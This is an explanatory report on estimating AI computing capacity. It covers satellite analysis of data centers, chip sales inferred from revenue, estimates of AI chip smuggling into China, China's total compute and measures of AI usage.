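The *server overhead* covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server, and the *IT overhead* covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the two into a single factor of 1.74. For example, if each chip draws 1,000 watts, a site with 100 MW of IT power can run about 57,000 chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of one chip and dividing by the speed of an H100 gives the site's capacity in H100e.

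Epoch AI infers the type of chip in a data center mostly from who owns the site and when it opened. It keeps separate estimates of which companies own which chips, and it assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold. For example, it assigns Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips to a Google building that opened in early 2026.

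This inference about chips greatly affects estimates of a site's computing capacity. Among the largest sites in Epoch AI's list, Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100 equivalents, while Stargate Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. Abilene has 57% more computing capacity per megawatt because its chips are more efficient. Assigning the wrong chip to a site could therefore cause a bigger error than the usual uncertainty about its power.

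Data sheets and press releases are also easy to misread. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the figure, so Epoch AI halves it. Nvidia's GB200 is a package of two B200 chips, but people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, so taking the phrase literally would double the estimate.

Some of the published figures also depend on one another. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using that estimate to work out what the data centers contain would be circular. Epoch AI therefore uses only the parts of its ownership data that don't depend on that analysis. Its cost estimates can't be used to check the other figures either, because it calculates them by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt.

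In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support this reply on power. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for chips, and better images will not resolve it, because converting megawatts to H100e relies on sales and ownership records.

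### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are most useful for checking a company's claims about something visible. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from about the end of 2025 to December 2026.

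Satellite images have cast doubt on some companies' claims about their data centers. In April 2026, Fermi America's website said that the first stage of construction at its Project Matador was complete, but Cleanview, a firm that sells data on the industry, found from satellite images that none of the data center buildings had begun to rise. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images of xAI's second data center in Memphis, Tennessee, suggested 350 MW of cooling capacity, about a third of the claimed gigawatt.

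Photographs helped to expose a permit breach at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting turbines was enough to check compliance because the permit limited their number and they stand outdoors. Training happens inside the building, so compliance with a limit on training compute can't be checked by a similar count from above.

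Announcements and permits are the main evidence about future capacity, and Epoch AI's projections have slipped too. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW of total facility power in May 2026. In late November 2026, it put the site's IT power at 676 MW, or about 810 MW in total at the usual factor of 1.2. Over the same year, the expected completion of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. A dataset that mixes operating and planned capacity needs separate error ranges for the two, because the factor of 1.4 does not allow for delays.

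### How much of the world is on the list

Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity for December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That estimate puts the world's total at about 2.2 times the capacity on the list, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.3 times.

When Epoch AI adds up its estimates for 99 sites, the errors partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. An error that affects every site in the same direction, such as a wrong cooling overhead, stays in the total. Most of the gap between 1.3 and 3.3 comes from not knowing how much is missing, rather than from either kind of error.

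*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the list covered about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity in July, with more than 60 sites. By mid-September it covered 44%, with 86 sites. Most of that increase must come from additions to the list.

Sites in some countries are more likely to be missing than sites in others. Only three of the 86 were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, describes as a limit of what open sources can verify. To balance the list, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside it. This brings in more countries, but any difference between the average American site and the average foreign one would partly reflect the different size requirements.

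Epoch AI's older dataset, *GPU clusters*, grew out of the collection by Pilz and colleagues, and Epoch AI estimates that it covered the same 10–20% in March 2025. It has over 500 entries, about five times as many as the list of data centers, but covers a much smaller share than the list. One reason is that computing has become concentrated in a few enormous sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

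The two datasets also rest on different evidence. *GPU clusters* relies mainly on news, press releases and reports by model developers, and Epoch AI did not routinely check its entries against satellite images. Epoch AI also anonymizes Chinese entries and rounds their specifications, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The older dataset remains useful for history because it goes back to 2019. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in the dataset and China had 15%. Many sites are also in the newer list, so adding the coverage of the two together would count those sites twice.

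### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works when few permits or company disclosures are available. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have very few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the north zone probably holds ordinary computers and excluded it.

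The remaining four buildings had dense cooling equipment, and the cooling model put their IT power at 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The lower generator figure is unsurprising, since backup power often falls short of peak load. All three figures describe what the buildings can support, which may be more than they use, since a finished building may still be half empty.

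The analysts looked for signs that each building was running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans had colored ghost images around them. Satellite cameras commonly record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan appears in a slightly different position in each color. These signs indicated that the first building was running in June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice of completion from September and added three months for installing the servers.

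Spinning fans do not show how full the building is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks across the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. This appears to explain why the entry gives only 216 MW for the four buildings once all are running, since 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW. If Huawei's racks are fuller than the district's average, the true figure is higher, by up to about a third.

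Finally, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips filled the racks, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The estimated total is 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

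As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye point out that the site would have used 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. This check rules out estimates that require more chips than were sold, but little else. An estimate half or twice as large would also pass, and the analysts used the same sales figures to choose the chip type.

The interval is still narrow enough for the study's main comparison. Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Within weeks, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the share to 5.5%. Even at the top of its interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Its rank within China is much less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e, which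 is inside Horinger's interval, so either campus could be larger.

### Users, workloads and smaller sites

A satellite image does not show who is using the chips in a data center. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab. When chips are rented, the tenant can also change without any visible change to the building. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its table lists Anthropic as the user even for September 2024, when xAI had only just opened the site, so the column apparently records the current tenant and is not a reliable guide to who trained which model.

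It is equally hard to see what the computers are being used for and how heavily. A single site may run experiments, train models and serve users. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity, but that is a typical range for the sites on its list, not a measurement of any one of them. Ordinary photographs can show that a fan is turning but not how fast. Heat-sensing satellites may help. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to pick up useful heat signatures from buildings and equipment. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to tell when some sites have started operating.

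The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, even though one such data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Small sites are a bigger problem, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Data centers below 100 MW attract less press coverage and may occupy part of an existing commercial building. Yet with chips as efficient as those at Abilene, 100 MW of IT power would support about 124,000 H100e. At 40% utilization of their 8-bit peak, these could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, or 25 times the EU threshold.

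## How many AI chips are there, and how many are missing from the records?

Estimates of the world's AI computing capacity start from the number of chips sold. Most chip designers don't publish that number, so analysts estimate it from the designers' published revenue.

### From revenue to chips

For one type of chip in one quarter, the calculation is

chips sold = computing revenue × share of revenue from this type ÷ average price

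Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by its price. Nvidia reports its computing revenue every quarter, and the total was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI deducts a few percent for software and rented computing, then works out each chip's share mostly from what Nvidia tells investors. In the last quarter of that year, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. Prices are harder to find because Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in the form most common at the time, so $11 billion would have bought between 260,000 and 330,000 of them.

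Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and part of that revenue pays for other components. By one estimate, an H100 server sold for about 38% more than its eight chips alone. Epoch AI thinks the average effect is much smaller because other companies assemble most of the servers. It made its price ranges wide enough to allow for the effect.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. He counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, called *dies*, so his Blackwell figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total number of chips is only 2% too low, because the overestimate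 of Hoppers offsets most of the underestimate of Blackwells. Its total computing capacity is about 7% too low, because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, which is a Hopper chip.

The Hopper figure is the weaker test of the two. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which at that price would mean about 5 million chips. But Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's statement, so its estimate of 4.3 million is not independent of his figure. The Blackwell shortfall is too large to be due to rounding. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or set its Blackwell prices too high.

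In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were in use. A month later Amazon said the number was just over 1.4 million, so the estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI had started from two large data centers, which it thought held about a million of the chips, and scaled up by guessing their share of the total. A later version of the same calculation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, and Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

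Google hasn't published a number that could be used to test the estimates for its TPUs in the same way. Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and divides that by a price per chip based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For the newest TPU in the model, outside estimates of the price run from $8,000 to $13,000, and the same spending would buy 60% more chips at the lower price.

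### The world total

Epoch AI's estimates for the six designers it tracks add up to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out, such as Meta, Intel and Cerebras, would add less than 10% to the stock.

Epoch AI gives the 20 million as a round figure without an interval, although its database has a range for each type of chip. We can estimate a rough interval from the errors in the two tests. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the total to Nvidia. If the Nvidia part is wrong by at most 15%, as the Blackwell count was, and the rest by at most a factor of 1.8, as the Trainium2 count was, the true total would be between about 15 and 28 million H100e.

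The figure is also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, which would more than double the stock in a year. Chips are added to the total when the designer sells them, so it includes some that don't yet have a building or electricity and others that have failed.

### Chips on their way to China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips smuggled into China are still counted in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them, but they are missing from China's share. Epoch AI's figures for who owns the world's chips leave them out, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

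Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. One follows chips leaving the legitimate supply chain (*diversion*), and the other looks at the market for them inside China (*resale*). Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two of the cases account for nearly 90% of that computing capacity.

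The larger case, at about 141,000 H100e, concerns the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company in Southeast Asia. They say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers did. The second case, at about 111,000 H100e, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been somewhere else.

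Physical counts can also mislead. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused in the Supermicro case allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off real Nvidia servers, then put them on dummies for inspectors to find. Officials cited in the article say a simpler warning sign was that the buyer in Bangkok lacked the data center capacity to run what it had bought. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan is not a red flag.

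### The assumption that matters most

Epoch AI adjusts the 282,000 H100e in three steps. First, it lets the Supermicro figure vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips, because the chips in these cases may never have reached China. It then assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, with a 90% confidence interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides the result by the share of all diversion that has come to light, using a median of about 25%.

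If we take the middle of each range, we count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, which come to about 190,000 H100e. Eighty percent of that is about 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws random values for all the uncertain inputs thousands of times, and gets a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

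Almost all of that range comes from the last step. The accuracy assumption can change the result by at most a factor of 1.5. The report's main text gives an interval of 10% to 80% for the detected share, though a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Dividing 153,000 by 80% and by 10% gives 190,000 and 1.5 million, which is nearly the simulation's whole interval.

No data on chip smuggling support the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33%. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct earlier shipments from the records. That is a reasonable argument for a rate above a few percent, but it gives little reason to choose 20% over 60%.

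### The market inside China

The resale estimate avoids the detection rate and needs different guesses instead:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through such sellers

Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise, and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another a single order of 2,000. For 2024 Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, while buyers arrange the rest themselves. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Dividing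 by 82% to include the chips that buyers arrange themselves gives about 144,000.

There was less reporting on the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had banned exports of the H20 to China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller handled about $400 million.

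The width of the estimated range depends on how closely the sellers' volumes are assumed to move together. If they were independent, high and low values would cancel and the total would look far too certain, whereas giving every seller the same volume would prevent any cancelling and make the range very wide. Epoch AI assumed that each seller's volume partly follows the market and partly varies on its own. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

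### Combining the two

Epoch AI gets its final figure by taking a weighted average of the random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion. The median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing and 3% of the world's.

The final interval is narrower than either of the two intervals averaged to produce it. Averaging justifiably narrows a range when the errors are independent, but here they are only partly independent. Five cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list, and some of the chips the *Financial Times* reported on the black market may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging also assumes that each method is roughly right. Someone who thinks either method might be wrong, but doesn't know which, should keep a range of about 200,000 to 2 million.

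More cases have surfaced since April 2026. In October, US prosecutors charged a computer supplier over servers worth more than $300 million. In November, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true and the chips moved before the end of 2025, the documented total would rise to between 410,000 and 520,000 H100e, depending on how many of these chips Epoch AI had already counted under Megaspeed. That total would rule out the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

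Detecting enough new chips to double the list would not justify doubling the estimated total. Dividing the new count by 25% again would be correct only if three undetected chips existed for every newly detected one. But if the old estimate was right, it already counted the new chips as undetected, so the analyst should raise the detected share instead. New detections should therefore move the lower end of the range more than the upper end.

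The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Huang told the US Senate in December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens, but Huang's statement does not help estimate how many chips are smuggled.

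### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Timothy Fist made the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Their simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China.

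Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and claimed stock could be far more or far less than a year's sales.

The table compares their result with two later ones. The second comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The ranges are Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals.

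| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they share much of their material. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of sellers largely from CNAS. The results are also fragile. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when news of the Supermicro case broke.

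Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figures in number of chips and 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). The two percentages differ because the estimates assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share were H100s.

### Mirror trade statistics

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. An international shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. Economists call the two figures *mirror statistics*, and a large gap between them can be a sign of false declarations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports such a gap in the server trade from Malaysia to China, with China recording $3.8 billion of imports and Malaysia recording $0.6 billion of exports.

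Smuggling would produce this pattern, because the smuggler has a reason to lie about the shipment in Malaysia but not in China. Chinese law does not forbid importing the chips, so the shipment can enter China under its real description, which would invite questions in Malaysia. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers that the shipper had declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Malaysia's statistics would not record a shipment like that as an export of servers.

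A gap can also have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a wholesaler in Singapore, who sells them on to China, Malaysia will report an export to Singapore and China will report an import from Malaysia. The whole shipment then shows up as a gap, even though nobody lied. Malaysia makes many servers. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's plant in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks in Johor.

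Some countries' export figures exclude goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. Customs categories are broad, and the two countries may classify the same machine differently. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values exclude, but for goods as expensive as servers this adds only a few percent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. Not every server contains a restricted chip, so a false declaration does not necessarily conceal one.

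Analysts could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the gap was just as large before the export controls, whether it exists for other electronics on the same route, and whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for it. A gap that opened only for expensive servers, and only after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023, would be much stronger evidence than the total alone.

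If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. It can't be added to the diversion list, because some of the same servers may be counted in both. But smuggling on that scale through a single route would make the lowest estimates of total smuggling hard to defend.

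Searching customs records shipment by shipment finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger. Its method can prove individual cases but misses every shipment with a false label.

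Rising GPU imports into Malaysia are weaker evidence of smuggling than the gap. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But companies were building large data centers there at the time, and those would have needed the chips with or without smuggling.

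### China's total compute

Many of the chips in Malaysia serve Chinese customers remotely. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data center capacity in Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Until November 2026, American rules on exports to Malaysia mostly concerned where a chip went, and a company in China could legally rent one located in Malaysia. These chips belong in China's total only if the total measures use rather than location.

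ChinaTalk counts use. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, made up as follows:

| Source of computing | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

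The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Rented computing is the largest item, and ChinaTalk considers it the most uncertain. The newsletter asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves customers based in China, and none would say. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models would need, and its result was nearly the same. The ranges are so wide that this close agreement is partly luck, and ChinaTalk claims to be confident only to within a factor of ten.

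The legal share may have grown a lot since then. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. They include Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100. If sellers delivered all of them, these chips alone would exceed the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and China has sometimes restricted purchases of American chips.

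### How many chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese chip designers, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI also cites estimates by Bloomberg and the investment research firm Bernstein, and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports two more, from people familiar with Huawei's plans and from SemiAnalysis.

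| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Possibly only chips made entirely in China |
| SemiAnalysis, as McGuire reports it | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips, limited by a shortage of memory |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | The Ascend 910C only |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Planned output |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
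| SemiAnalysis, as Epoch AI reports it | 805,000 | 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C |

The two SemiAnalysis figures are more consistent than they look. The firm also said that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so 805,000 chips would need about 1.46 million dies. Both estimates are therefore consistent with the same die supply, but they differ in whether they assume Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the dies, to finish the chips.

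Much of the remaining disagreement comes from where the parts were made. American rules forbid TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. McGuire writes that TSMC nonetheless made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI reports that a later teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. With these foreign parts, Huawei could assemble far more chips in 2025 than it could have with Chinese parts alone. If the Commerce Department meant only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suggests, 200,000 and 805,000 could both be about right.

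Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Another 430,000 will depend on what remains of the foreign stockpile and on memory smuggled in 2025, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025. This adds less support for the higher figure than an independent estimate would, because Epoch AI had earlier chosen SemiAnalysis's numbers over the others for being more detailed. Epoch AI converts the 2025 output to 530,000 H100e, with a confidence interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval covers small errors in SemiAnalysis's count but not the possibility that a rival estimate is right, since Bernstein's 700,000 chips would come to only about 385,000 H100e. If Huawei finished only 200,000 chips of any kind in 2025,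 all of them 910Cs, its output was about 150,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total for China would be too high by roughly 380,000 H100e, or 14%.

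## How can the scale of AI use be estimated?

Researchers can estimate how much people use AI from companies' user counts, surveys, samples of traffic, and totals of the tokens that models process, though each source leaves out a different part of that use. The number of chips in the world sets only an upper limit on use.

### Company user counts

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Earlier that year, it had counted more than 900 million for ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app has reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), but Google counts users monthly. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app at any time in the month, so Gemini's weekly figure is almost certainly lower, and the gap between the two apps is wider than the difference between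 the reported figures.

Adding the two counts doesn't give a total, because many people use both apps. Both counts also miss most users in China, where neither company offers its chatbot. Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that a Chinese government agency put the country's generative AI users at more than 700 million, over half the population, at the end of June.

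A user count gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a week and to a programmer who spends all day running *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling a model at each one. It also misses people who use a model through another company's software. That software sends its requests through an *API*, an interface for programs, and the model's developer may see only one customer even if the software has a million users.

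### Surveys of workers and firms

Unlike a developer's own count, a survey can cover every company's products at once. But surveys of "AI use" produce very different percentages, often because they ask different questions. For example, a Chinese agency found that over half the population used generative AI, while just over 30% of manufacturing firms above a certain size used AI.

In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI use, and the polling company Gallup surveys employees. The two kinds of survey can give different results because firms differ in size. Suppose an economy has ten firms with 1,000 workers each, all of which use AI, and 90 firms with five workers each, none of which do. A survey of firms would find that 10% use AI. If 30% of the workers in the large firms use AI, a survey of workers would find that 29% do. The results can also differ because the person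 who answers for a firm may not know that employees use chatbots on their own initiative.

The period a survey asks about matters as much as the unit it counts. Someone who uses a chatbot once a month counts as a user in a survey about the past year, but has only about a one-in-four chance of counting in one about the past week. In 2025, Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used a stricter measure and asked about daily use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites the result as around 47% of developers. The respondents were programmers who visit the site and chose to answer, and they may well be keener on new tools than most programmers.

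A survey question's wording can also limit it to one kind of AI use. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling up AI agents, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Inc. Russia. That figure would not count a firm whose entire staff uses chatbots but not agents.

### Sampled conversations and intermediaries

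AI developers can study their users' conversations directly. OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT, and Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models. Each company samples only its own traffic, so even a large sample describes only that company's product, and a rival's users may want something quite different.

Sampling conversations also gives heavy users more weight. Someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to be drawn each time as someone who has one. So if 30% of conversations concern work, it doesn't follow that 30% of users use the product for work.

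Outsiders can learn about several developers at once from intermediaries. OpenRouter passes requests from other companies' software to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI* report covered 100 trillion tokens and found that the average request contained about 6,000 tokens of input and produced about 800 of output. The data exclude people who use chatbots directly and companies that buy directly from developers.

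OpenRouter also sorts its traffic into people, agents and a mixed group. It scores each customer's access key on seven signals, such as how often the key's requests call on other software and how much time passes between requests. By this measure, agents' token use overtook people's on February 6, 2026. Agents' use has since grown 14-fold to 7.3 trillion tokens, and people's has grown 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that publicized the figures, is an investor in OpenRouter.

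Most of the agents' tokens are repeats, because an agent rereads the task so far at each step. The provider keeps that text in a *cache* so that the model doesn't have to process it from scratch. Inc. Russia puts the cached share at over 85%, and El Universal's *25 veces no es 25 por ciento* puts it at about 70%. Excluding cached tokens, agents used less than 1.1 trillion tokens by the first estimate and about 2.2 trillion by the second. People's 1.4 trillion tokens also include an unknown amount of cached text, so it is unclear whether agents have overtaken people in uncached tokens.

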